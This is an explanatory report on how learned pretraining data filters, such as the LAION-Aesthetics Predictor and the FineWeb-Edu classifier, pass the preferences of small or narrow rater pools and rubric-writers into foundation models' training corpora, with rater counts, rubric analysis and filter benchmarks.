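# How a small rater pool's preferences spread through learned data filters into foundation models

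## What a learned data filter does

A learned data filter is a model that scores each candidate item for a foundation model's pretraining corpus, so that developers can leave out the low-scoring items. The filter is separate from the foundation model and much smaller. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, such as chatbots, coding assistants or image generators. The pretraining corpus is the text or images used in the first stage of training, and most of it comes from the web. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text, while an image generator learns from pictures with captions.

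Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of the archive. Each monthly crawl covers three to five billion addresses, which is only part of the web. The crawler prioritises sites that many other sites link to, and English is overrepresented. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps material that model developers do not want, such as hate speech, because some researchers need it, so developers have to choose what their models should learn from.

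No developer can make that choice by reading every document. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data behind its language models, began the web corpus for *Olmo 3* (2025) with 252.6 billion documents. At one second per document, a person working nonstop would need about 8,000 years.

### From crawl to corpus

Developers instead run the material through a series of programs. After the crawl, one program extracts the readable text from the page code. Hand-written rules then remove obvious rubbish. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a language detector did not recognise as English, and pages with telltale formatting, such as those where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. Deduplication removes exact and near copies, since the same text can appear on many sites. In the Olmo 3 pipeline,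 the rules cut the 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut them further to 9.7 billion.

The learned filter is applied only after that. It is usually a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes or estimates how strongly an item belongs to one. Some text classifiers work directly from the words. Others start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a larger model produces to represent a text or an image, with similar items getting similar lists. Once a page about photosynthesis has been turned into a few hundred numbers, the filter only has to learn which combinations of numbers go with high scores.

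Developers then choose a minimum score and train on the items that reach it. They can also use the scores to give better-rated items more weight. The Olmo 3 team sorted its pages by score into twenty tiers within each of 24 topics so that it could draw more heavily on the upper tiers. The AI company Reflection, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with 501 billion parameters, kept the top nine of twenty tiers and trained on the best pages about twice.

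Reflection's figures also show how much text the learned filter removes. The company's English web text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens (the words and word pieces on which a language model trains) to 47.0 trillion after deduplication, 14.9 trillion after the rules and 6.7 trillion after the classifier. The rules removed 68% of the tokens left after deduplication, and the classifier removed 55% of the rest. Rules can also skew the data by subject. Reflection calculated that one standard set would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in its curated web pages on mathematics, code and science, so it wrote separate rules for those subjects. A skew in a finished corpus may therefore have arisen before the learned filter was applied. To isolate the filter's effect, an audit has to compare the data just before scoring with the data just after.

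### What filters imitate

Human ratings are the most direct thing a filter can imitate. People score a sample of items, and a model learns to predict how they would have scored the rest.

A filter trained on a reference corpus doesn't need raters to score web pages, because developers express their judgment of quality by choosing the examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes how developers train a classifier to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web pages, rank the whole pool by the classifier's score, and keep the top fraction. OpenAI filtered the crawl for GPT-3 with a classifier of this type, using Wikipedia, books and a set of pages popular on Reddit as its examples of quality. The open dataset project DCLM instead used instructions with model answers, and explanations from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple ones.

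To use a language model as a judge, developers write a rubric, give it to a large language model as a prompt, and collect the model's scores for a sample of pages. Running such a model over billions of pages would cost too much (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*), so developers train a small model to reproduce the scores, a step called distillation. Reflection built its English classifier this way, from a handwritten prompt and several hundred thousand labelled documents. For image data, developers sometimes skip distillation and have the judge score everything. For *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a vision-language model scored every image, and the developers kept the top 70% by aesthetic score among those that passed the other checks.

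Caption-image similarity is a narrower measure of how well a caption fits its picture. Filters usually compute it with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web to place a picture and its caption close together in one embedding space, so such a filter imitates how people on the web caption pictures. The pipeline in *BlendFusion* (2026) can apply both a similarity threshold and an aesthetic threshold. A dull photograph with an accurate caption would pass the similarity check but might fail the aesthetic one.

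Unlike a learned filter, a blocklist does not generalise. C4, an early and still popular filtered version of Common Crawl, drops any page that contains a word from a fixed list of "bad words", and anyone can read the list and dispute an entry. A learned filter's criteria are encoded in its numerical weights, and it applies them to billions of items that no rater or judge has scored.

Preference training also relies on raters, but it comes after pretraining. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. These rankings shape the model's behaviour directly, while the ratings behind a data filter affect it only by changing the corpus.

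### Two filters in outline

For images, the best-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a small model that predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The widely used version multiplies each number in an image's CLIP embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. LAION, a nonprofit, had collected 5.86 billion links to captioned images from Common Crawl, and it scored the 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million (a quarter) scored at least 5, 12 million (half a percent) at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the images that scored at least 5. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), the ratings came mostly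 from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts.

The counterpart for text is the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues built at Hugging Face. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a linear model, on top of an existing text embedding, to predict these scores, using 410,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. When they ran it over FineWeb, their pool of 15 trillion tokens, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, 1.3 trillion tokens remained, under 9% of the pool. Filtering brought the kind of improvement developers use it for, at least on school-like examinations. A test model trained on the filtered pages scored 37% on MMLU, a broad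 multiple-choice test, and 57% on the science questions of ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

### How common such filters are

Learned filtering is close to standard for text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) describes fast word-based classifiers trained on English reference corpora as the prevailing choice, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call classifier-based filtering a cornerstone of many prominent datasets and models. Developers' reports from the past year describe the same practice. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) only on English crawl text from the upper quality buckets of its classifiers, and noticed after training had begun that some translated advertisements and small talk had also scored high. *GLM-5* (2026) added a DCLM-style classifier to its existing ones, plus another, based on Wikipedia entries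 and language-model labels, to recover useful facts from lower-rated pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) kept pages that did well on a combined score covering criteria from grammar to "thematic depth". *A.X K2* (2026) had 16.2 trillion candidate tokens, more than it could use, and chose among them partly by an educational-value score. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes a classifier trained on annotations by another language model, Qwen3-32B.

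These teams have different ideas of quality. Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages that its staff had hand-picked as clearly good or clearly bad. The DCLM classifier scored 0.65 and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The set was meant to be tricky, but the classifiers did not do much better on an ordinary sample of pages, where they scored 0.60 and 0.66 respectively at predicting the verdicts of Reflection's own language-model judge.

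Image pipelines also routinely use aesthetic scores, and developers often raise the minimum score as training progresses. The minimum for *Mage-Flow* (2026) rose from 4.5 in the first stage to 6.5 in the last, and the one for *JoyAI-Image* (2026) rose from 3.0 to 4.6. The open dataset *MONET* (2026) excludes images below 5.0 from its two largest sources. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also uses an aesthetic model, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) trains its own, drawing on methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. Because the predictors differ, a 5.0 in one pipeline may not mean the same as a 5.0 in another.

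This is not a complete survey, and the makers of the strongest models disclose less. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's filtering methods, a description that does not specify what the classifiers detect.

Filtering does not always help. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of an extra filter that kept 43% of the developers' 1.18 billion records. It made image generation worse overall and badly damaged the rendering of text, so they left it out. That filter consisted largely of simple rules on things like brightness and shape, so the result tells us little about aesthetic scoring. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) challenges filtering more generally. The researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters on a small sample of Common Crawl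 and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave better results when the model was large enough and made enough passes over the data. They estimate that the same could become true of a full 240-trillion-token crawl at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), pretraining Beam took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, some 300,000 times less. Filters may well loosen as computing budgets grow, but that estimate suggests they will not disappear soon.

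### Whose preferences, and how strongly

When a small model selects a large model's training data, it matters whose preferences the small model has learned and how strongly they affect the large one. A filter can score some kinds of content above others without changing the corpus much, if the threshold is loose. Even if the corpus changes, a model trained on it may not end up with different values, because it may learn much the same things from either corpus or later training may override the difference.

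The people whose judgments a filter imitates are its rater pool, and a pool can be "small" in two senses: few in number or narrow in kind. Suppose *n* people, drawn at random from some group, rate a picture, and a developer takes their average as an estimate of what the wider public would say. The expected squared error is

σ²/*n* + (*m*<sub>group</sub> − *m*<sub>public</sub>)²

where σ² is the variance of ratings within the group and the two *m*'s are the average ratings that the whole group and the whole public would give. Recruiting more people shrinks the left-hand term. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, that term is 1 with four raters and 0.01 with four hundred. The right-hand term does not move. If the group likes the picture one point more than the public does, four hundred raters from that group will report the group's taste very precisely and still be a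 point off.

Adding raters fixes a pool that is too small, but a narrow pool needs different kinds of raters. Either fault becomes systematic once a filter learns from the ratings, because the filter applies the same quirks to every item it scores. The number of labels doesn't reveal either fault. FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 labels all came from one language model under one prompt, so they reflect the preferences of the few people who settled on that prompt and any leanings the model already had. LAION's predictor learned from many people's ratings, so the more serious doubt is about what kind of people they were.

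## Whose ratings trained the image filter

The pictures used to train the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor had anywhere from one rater to hundreds each. Christoph Schuhmann, the German high school teacher who founded LAION, trained the widely used version on three collections of rated pictures: photographs from a competition website, AI-generated images, and logos. Thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, voted on the photographs. The generated images had 294 raters and the logos had 18, and most pictures in both of those collections had only one rater.

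Taylor and colleagues uncovered most of these facts through trace ethnography, a method of reconstructing what a group did from the documents and records it left behind. They worked from LAION's announcement, the code and data repositories, the academic paper on the photographs, and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explained how he had built the predictor. The video was unlisted, and they found it only by searching LAION's public Discord server. Because they interviewed nobody, they could document what went into the predictor much better than the reasons for it, and they say they could not establish why Schuhmann chose these three collections.

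The counts below are theirs.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2012 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Pictures | Photographs entered in online contests | Images generated from users' prompts | Logos from LAION's web collection |
| Rated pictures | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all training pictures | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Ratings per picture, mean (median) | 210.1 (201) | 1.2 (1) | 1.48 (1) |
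| What people rated, from 1 to 10 | Quality as an entry on a set theme | Aesthetic value | Personal preference and professional look |
| Raters | Members of a photography site, total unpublished | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 volunteers |

### Photographers voting on photographs

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) built the Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) dataset from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where members enter photographs in themed contests and vote on one another's work. The three entries with the highest average scores win ribbons. The researchers collected pictures from 1,447 contests, and each picture had between 78 and 549 votes.

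In a July 2010 contest called "Skyscape", members had a week to vote on 136 submissions. They cast 16,009 votes, with an average score of 5.64. That is about 118 votes per picture, so at least 118 people took part, assuming nobody could vote twice on the same entry.

Nobody has published the total number of voters. Murray and colleagues wrote of "hundreds of amateur and professional photographers", but their own later work suggests there were many more. In *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014) counted 27,557 people who had commented on AVA's pictures, of whom 3,983 had written at least a hundred comments and one had written 24,232. Not all voters were commenters or vice versa, since a member could vote without commenting or comment after a contest had closed. But members wrote about 87% of the comments while voting was open,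 when they could comment on a picture only after scoring it, so most of the 27,557 had probably voted too.

AVA's pool was large but narrow. People joined the site because they took photography seriously, and they judged pictures the way photographers do. Marchesotti and colleagues listed 149 technical words, such as "exposure" and "texture", and found at least one of them in 77% of the comments. Murray and colleagues saw this as a strength because they wanted to know how hobbyists and professionals understand beauty in a photograph, but it is less obviously a strength in a filter for the whole web. The members were also interested in more than technique, since four of the five contests that drew the most votes per picture called for nudes or lingerie.

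The best evidence on where the voters lived comes from the site's leaderboard. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active reviewers, who had made more than 7.5 million reviews between them. Of the 41 who gave a location, 39 (95%) were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Even if the other nine all lived elsewhere, those 39 would be more than three quarters of the top 50. Buschek and Thorp describe the most active reviewers as mostly middle-aged enthusiasts from small American cities. But they looked at the leaderboard at least a decade after Murray's team collected its data, and the most active members may differ from the thousands who voted occasionally.

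Taylor and colleagues also conclude that the voters were mostly Western, but they infer this from the site being in English and from less than a third of the world's population being online between 2002 and 2012. A worldwide figure is weak evidence about the members of one website. The leaderboard is more direct evidence, but it covers only fifty people. Neither source is a survey of the voters.

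Buschek and Thorp end their discussion by suggesting that the taste of image generators comes partly from "a 65-year old mechanical engineer living in Southeastern Wisconsin", but any one person probably cast only a very small share of the votes in AVA. With 255,530 photographs and an average of 210.1 votes each, AVA contains nearly 54 million votes. The fifty top reviewers averaged about 150,000 reviews. If every one of those reviews were a vote on a picture in AVA, the fifty together would have cast 14% of the votes, and a typical one of them 0.3%. The real shares are probably smaller, because the leaderboard also covers contests held after 2012.

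Schuhmann's announcement describes the predictor as estimating how much people would like an image, but dpchallenge members were judging how good a photograph was as an entry on a given theme, so scores from different contests may not be comparable. Contests with gloomy themes had low average scores: 4.79 for "Despair", 4.80 for "Fear" and 4.82 for "Pain". Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the theme itself lowers scores, though these themes may also be harder to photograph well. A model trained on the raw averages can't distinguish these explanations and may learn to score such subjects lower.

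The averages also hide disagreement. One photograph in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, close to the middle of the scale, but its scores had a variance of 5.27, very high for this site. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. Murray and colleagues found more generally that, among pictures with similar averages, those that divided voters tended to be unconventional in style or subject. For this reason they published the full spread of votes for every picture, but Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages, so a picture that people either loved or hated counts the same as one with the same average that everybody found acceptable.

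### AI enthusiasts and logo volunteers

Simulacra Aesthetic Captions came out of the community experimenting with image generators in 2022. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, shared a bot in AI-art groups on Discord. Users typed a prompt, the bot generated images, and users rated the results from 1 to 10. Pressman wrote in his notes on the *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* that it was meant to collect feedback that would help AI-generated pictures satisfy human preferences. The users knew this and agreed to put their prompts, images and ratings in the public domain. The photographers on dpchallenge gave no such consent, and most of them voted years before there were image generators to train.

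According to Taylor and colleagues, the 50 most active of the 294 raters gave 87.4% of the ratings. That is roughly 3,100 ratings each, compared with about 90 for each of the other 244. The raters also wrote the prompts, so this group's interests shaped both what the pictures showed and how they were scored.

Letting anyone in those Discord groups vote did little to widen the pool of raters. In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna notes that although such rating systems are open to the public, most people who use them are already interested in synthetic images and know where to vote. Similarly, dpchallenge's voters were probably mostly people already interested in photography who knew about the site.

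LAION made the logo collection itself, to help the predictor judge pictures that contain text. Volunteers gave each logo separate scores for how much they liked it and how professional it looked. The collection is on the data-sharing site Hugging Face as *aesthetic logo ratings*, with one sentence of explanation. Taylor and colleagues believe they were the first to document it. The ratings are listed under 18 account names, but two are almost identical, so there may have been only 17 raters.

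One of these accounts may have given most of the ratings. It appears in every row of the site's preview, often as the only rater. If that were true of the whole table, this person would have supplied about two thirds of all the logo ratings, since the average logo had 1.48. The preview is not a random sample, however, so the real share could be lower. Taylor and colleagues write that in both Simulacra Aesthetic Captions and LAION-Logos "a single person" chose a majority of the ratings. Their counts show that the typical picture had one rater, but that rater could have been a different person for different pictures.

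The logo table also contains some ratings of −1, although the scale is supposed to start at 1. A −1 presumably marks a picture that a volunteer could not or would not rate, but the table includes these entries in its averages. One logo that got a 5 for preference from one volunteer and a −1 from another is listed with an average of 2. It isn't clear whether Schuhmann removed such entries before training.

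Relying on one rating per picture makes the scores noisy. For the photograph "Faceless", for example, a randomly chosen vote would typically differ from the average by about 2.3 points, while the mean of 210 such votes would typically be within 0.2 points of the average the whole membership would give. These random errors tend to cancel when a model learns from many thousands of pictures, but a preference shared by the fifty most active raters does not.

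### How much each group counted

The published counts differ, which affects estimates of each group's influence. In LAION's announcement, Schuhmann listed 250,000 photographs (a rounded total), 176,000 image-rating pairs from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions and 15,000 logos.

The sources' figures for the generated images measure different things. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports more than 238,000 images and more than 176,000 ratings. Taylor and colleagues' figure of 146,372 is the number of images with at least one rating. Multiplying it by their average of 1.2 ratings per image gives almost 176,000, so the figures agree, and about 92,000 of the generated images were never rated. Buschek and Thorp mistook ratings for images when they described the 176,000 as the top-scoring images in the set.

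The logo counts differ. The description on Hugging Face also gives about 15,000, but the table Schuhmann published there has 26,700 rows, in line with Taylor and colleagues' count. He may have added ratings after writing the description, so the predictor could have learned from the smaller set. By the announcement's figures, photographs would make up 57% of the training examples, generated images 40% and logos 3%.

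A similar but smaller discrepancy concerns the predictor's first version, which learned only from an early batch of Simulacra ratings. The announcement gives 5,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, while LAION's page for the resulting dataset gives 4,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. Either way, LAION selected a collection of 120 million images using a predictor trained on only a few thousand ratings from Pressman's Discord users.

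In the second version, AVA supplied more than 99% of the ratings but only about 60% of the pictures. The predictor learned from one average score per photograph, so about 210 votes on a dpchallenge photograph together carried about as much weight as one Discord user's rating of one generated image.

If the 50 most active Simulacra raters gave 87.4% of the ratings behind 34% of the pictures, they supplied about 30% of the predictor's training material. Adding the logo volunteers brings this rough estimate to 36%, or 38% using the announcement's counts, from at most 68 people. It is therefore fair to say that more than a third of the training material reflects "a few people's taste", but this is not true of the photographs. Many people rated those, and the problem is that they were all members of one English-language photography website.

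All this assumes that every picture had the same weight, which is open to dispute. In the video, Schuhmann explained that his "subjective taste" had led him to "have every dataset once in the training data". Taylor and colleagues take him to mean that he weighted the three datasets equally. If so, each would account for a third of the training, a logo would count nearly ten times as much as a photograph, and those 68 people would have supplied more than 60% of the total. The more natural reading is that he included each dataset once, without repeating any to increase its influence. Taylor and colleagues seem to rely on that reading when they link the predictor's bias toward photorealism to the fact that most of its training data was photographs.

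### The founder's choices

Schuhmann worked alone on the predictor. He trained several small neural networks of different designs on the same ratings, and some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately than the simple linear model he chose. He preferred the linear model because, when he used it to rank LAION's images, it gave what the announcement calls "in our subjective view the visually most appealing results". In the video he also said it had worked best "just from visual inspection".

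He had other options for the data. A copy of his files in *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, uploaded by the Hugging Face user camenduru, includes models trained on AVA and the logos without the AI enthusiasts' Simulacra ratings. Photographs would have made up about nine tenths of the pictures used to train those models. LAION sorted its collection with a predictor trained with the Simulacra ratings included.

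The evidence supports a weaker claim than Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that the predictor "was designed to the taste of one particular white, western, man". Schuhmann did not rate the pictures in AVA, and all the models he compared had learned from other people's ratings. Their errors were also close, so his preference decided between models that can't have scored the training pictures very differently. They may have differed more on the billions of unrated web images, where he compared them by eye because he had no ratings to check against.

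### What the makers disclosed

The makers disclosed many of these weaknesses. In the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, Pressman cautioned that its participants were "largely WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and that their preferences "are not universal among humanity". He had not surveyed the users but assumed that most lived in the United States and Europe. Since they were mainly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, he expected their taste to lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric, etc." He also acknowledged that a handful of users had given most of the ratings and that their preferences dominated the set.

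Ten years earlier, Murray and colleagues had also warned that researchers had accepted scores from photography sites without examining the context in which people gave them. As a result, they wrote, it was hard to know what a model trained on such scores had learned.

The predictor did not come with these warnings. Its short description, reproduced on Hugging Face as *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, explains the score as how much people like an image "on average" and does not specify which people. To find out, a developer who downloaded only the predictor would have had to trace the training sets and read the documentation for each, and LAION-Logos had hardly any.

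Schuhmann encouraged others to experiment with different designs for the predictor, newer versions of CLIP and larger sets of ratings, and the announcement invited anyone with questions or an interest in helping to join LAION's Discord. He also asked for volunteers to recreate the steps that prepared the training data, because he could no longer find his code. LAION recommended against using its main image collection, from which the predictor selected images, for finished commercial products. As of January 2026, when Taylor and colleagues were writing, LAION had not released a successor to the predictor.

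## Whose judgment trained the text filters

Human judgment entered the best-known text filters indirectly, through Reddit users voting on links, volunteers editing Wikipedia, language models following a prompt, and the small teams that chose the examples or wrote the prompts. The developers never asked a crowd to rate web pages, so these filters have no equivalent of the dpchallenge voters.

### Editors and upvoters

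OpenAI built its filter for GPT-3 from material that other people had already sorted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes a simple classifier trained to distinguish good examples from ordinary crawl text. The good examples included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI had gathered for its previous model. The classifier learned roughly how strongly each word indicated one group or the other, and gave every new page a score between 0 and 1.

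According to Penedo and colleagues, WebText consists of pages outside Wikipedia that were linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). A handful of users could therefore turn a page into an example of quality without knowing it. They were voting on whether a link deserved attention on Reddit, perhaps because it was funny or because they agreed with it. Wikipedia's editors were likewise writing an encyclopedia under that site's rules on tone and citation, and weren't trying to set a standard for the rest of the web.

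OpenAI did not apply a fixed cut-off. Its code compared each page's score with a random number, and the published formula implies that a page with score *s* had this chance of staying in:

(2 − *s*)<sup>−9</sup>

A page with a perfect score was always kept. A page scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one scoring 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one scoring 0 had a 1 in 512 chance. OpenAI chose the exponent to match the distribution of the classifier's scores on WebText, so the pages Reddit users had picked also determined how strict the filter was. The crawl shrank from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of its original size.

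The good examples also went into the training mix. An expanded version of WebText made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, because OpenAI went through it nearly three times. Reddit's voters thus influenced the training data both directly, by picking pages, and indirectly, by supplying the examples the filter used to pick others.

*AboutMe* (2024), a study of English pretraining filters, lists several other developers that used similar sources. The Pile, an open dataset, used a classifier based on pages linked from Reddit. Meta's LLaMA and the open dataset RedPajama used one based on pages that Wikipedia cites. The CCNet pipeline ranked pages by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicted their text.

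### Explanations from Reddit and from chatbots

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried different examples of quality in *DataComp-LM*. Their project, DCLM, gives researchers a fixed pool of crawl text and a fixed recipe for training and testing models, so any difference in results should come from the choice of data. Their filter is a fastText classifier, a fast and simple program that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages.

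Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions with model-written answers, most of them reportedly from GPT-4. The other half were chosen by Reddit's voters and came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum for simple explanations. Li and colleagues paired each question with its highest-scoring answer, taking the longer one if two tied. They kept the pair if the question had a score of at least 0, the answer had a score of at least 5, and the thread had at least three comments.

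In both halves, someone asks for something and gets an explanation. A classifier that uses only words and word pairs presumably learns the vocabulary of helpful answers. The OpenHermes half may also reflect the preferences of GPT-4's raters. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 on people's rankings of its answers, so those people may have had a small influence on which web pages score well, although they were judging how a chatbot should respond.

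### A language model as the rater

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rate training data for phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python code. They began by reading random samples of public code. Many samples were useless to a learner because they depended on other files, only set options, or buried an algorithm in a badly documented function. The researchers thought a person would find it frustrating to learn programming from such code and guessed that a language model would have the same trouble.

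"Textbooks Are All You Need" used GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 of more than 35 million code files for "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". A small classifier learned to predict these ratings from embeddings of the files, and was used to cut the collection from over 35 billion tokens to about 6 billion. The paper's example of a high rating is a set of short, labelled functions for comparing vectors. Its example of a low rating is part of a plug-in for the text editor Vim, made up almost entirely of lines that set starting values. The plug-in is real software that somebody needed, but a beginner would learn little from it.

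A model with 350 million parameters scored 12.19% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, when trained on the unfiltered code. When trained on the filtered code, it scored 17.68% with less than half as many training steps. Gunasekar and colleagues describe their use of GPT-4 as "merely a way to avoid tedious human-annotation efforts". On that view, the preference for code that suits beginners was the researchers' own.

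### The FineWeb-Edu rubric

Penedo and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole web, with a much longer prompt. They tried several formats and chose one from Yuan and colleagues that builds up a page's score one point at a time. Llama-3-70B reads an extract, justifies its score in up to 100 words and then gives it. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the documentation page for the finished filter, shows how Llama scored 46,867 pages that the team set aside for testing.

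| Point | A page earns it if it | Share of pages with this total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.1% |
| 1 | gives some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements | 56.6% |
| 2 | touches on matters relevant to education, but is superficial, disorganised or a poor fit with educational standards | 22.0% |
| 3 | is coherent, suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula, even if it is incomplete or too complex for grade school | 7.3% |
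| 4 | is clear and highly useful at grade-school level or below, like a textbook chapter with exercises | 1.7% |
| 5 | is outstanding for teaching in primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning, an easy style and no complex or non-educational content | 0.3% |

The points can't be added up if the criteria are read literally, because a page earns the second point for being somewhat superficial or muddled, and an excellent page is neither. Llama has to treat the list as a scale and pick the level that best describes the page.

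The rubric favours the early school years. The team said it focused on grade school and middle school, but the prompt never mentions middle school. It refers to teaching "from primary school to grade school levels", which are nearly the same thing in American usage. A page cannot earn a fourth point if its ideas are too advanced for young children.

This has a limited effect because the team kept every page that scored at least 3. A sound introduction to a university subject could miss the fourth point for being too hard and still stay in. Pages that don't teach anything fare worse under the rubric. A short story, a match report or a forum argument may be very well written, but it probably lacks the "key concepts relevant to school curricula" needed for the third point. Only about 9% of the test pages scored 3 or higher.

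Hugging Face also warns that the classifier may lean towards academic-looking text at the higher scores, which would be odd for a rubric written with children in mind. The small classifier learns whatever tends to go with a high score, including style.

### The rubric's writers, the judge and its trainers

The FineWeb paper does not credit the prompt to any one of its eight authors. The Hugging Face team decided that a good page is one that helps teach children, partly because Microsoft and Meta had reported good results with educational data.

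But the prompt refers to "educational standards" and "school curricula" without naming a country. One country's history syllabus leaves out much of what another's covers, so Llama's judgments had to depend on what it had learned about schools, presumably mostly from English text.

The people who rated answers for Meta partly shaped how Llama judges educational quality. Meta tuned the model on their preferences between answers, and they may have rewarded a tidy, explanatory style. Penedo and colleagues also mention that Meta had used classifiers for educational content when it assembled Llama 3's pretraining data, so the model had learned from text that an earlier filter of the same kind had helped select.

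One way to separate the rubric's influence from the judge's is to keep the rubric and change the judge. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, using the FineWeb-Edu prompt with three language models: Google's Gemma, a Mistral model and a newer Llama. They trained a small scoring model on each judge's labels. The one trained on Gemma's labels gave the highest scores and the one trained on Llama's the lowest, but all three ranked pages in much the same order, with rank correlations above 0.87 (1 would be an identical order).

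This suggests that most of the preference comes from the rubric, at least in how pages are ranked. The result may overstate the rubric's influence, because the three scoring models used the same embedding and all three judges learned from much the same web data and may share its biases.

The choice of judge matters more if developers use a fixed cut-off. A page that gets a 3 from Gemma may get only a 2 from Llama, so the same cut-off would keep different amounts of text with each judge. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a fixed percentage of pages.

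### A human panel for 35 languages

Ali and colleagues used a small human panel to choose the judges for JQL, their method for filtering text in 35 European languages. The panel's 15 members had backgrounds in computer science, English studies, physics and mathematics. Three members scored each of 511 English web pages, so each member scored about 100 on average.

The researchers drew the pages from Hugging Face's published labels, taking 100 for each Llama score from 0 to 4. They report that only 11 pages with a score of 5 were available, which is puzzling because Hugging Face's test set alone contained 125.

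At least two of the three scorers gave the same score on 78.5% of the pages. If they had picked at random from the six possible scores, this would have happened 44% of the time, so the panel did much better than chance but was far from unanimous. The highest and lowest scores were no more than two points apart on 86% of the pages. On the other 14%, they differed by three points or more, so one scorer could rate a page as nearly worthless while another rated it as a good lesson. Ali and colleagues looked at the pages with the most disagreement and concluded that their educational value was a matter of opinion.

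The panel's members also agreed partly because they were trained. Their instructions were the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and in a pilot without a training session, some people misunderstood the task despite having written instructions. After training, the members could apply Hugging Face's rubric fairly consistently. Their scores can therefore be used to measure how well a language model follows the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes good training data or whether 15 other people choosing for themselves would have wanted anything similar.

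To cover the other languages, the researchers machine-translated the 511 pages, using DeepL for 22 languages and GPT-4o for 13, and kept the panel's English scores. They then compared candidate judges by how closely each one's ranking matched the panel's. Gemma, Mistral and Llama did best among the model families, and the researchers used them to label 14 million pages. The panel scored no pages originally written in Maltese or Estonian. If Estonian teaching materials look different from translated American ones, this test could not have identified the judge that rated them more accurately. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the machine translation as a limitation and say labelling by hand in every language was not feasible.

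### Benchmarks as the final arbiter

Developers train small models on differently filtered data, give them all the same tests, and keep the filter whose model scores highest. They don't select for how faithfully a filter represents its raters, so the people who write the tests can in effect veto the raters' preferences.

Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models while building FineWeb, and judged their choices on eight benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. They selected benchmarks whose scores varied little between repeat runs, rose steadily during training and were better than guessing even for a small model. These criteria are sensible for reliable measurement, but they don't ensure that the benchmarks cover the skills people want. The team also used benchmarks to set FineWeb-Edu's cut-off, choosing 3 as the best compromise between knowledge tests, on which the filter helped most,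 and others such as HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most likely continuation of a short passage.

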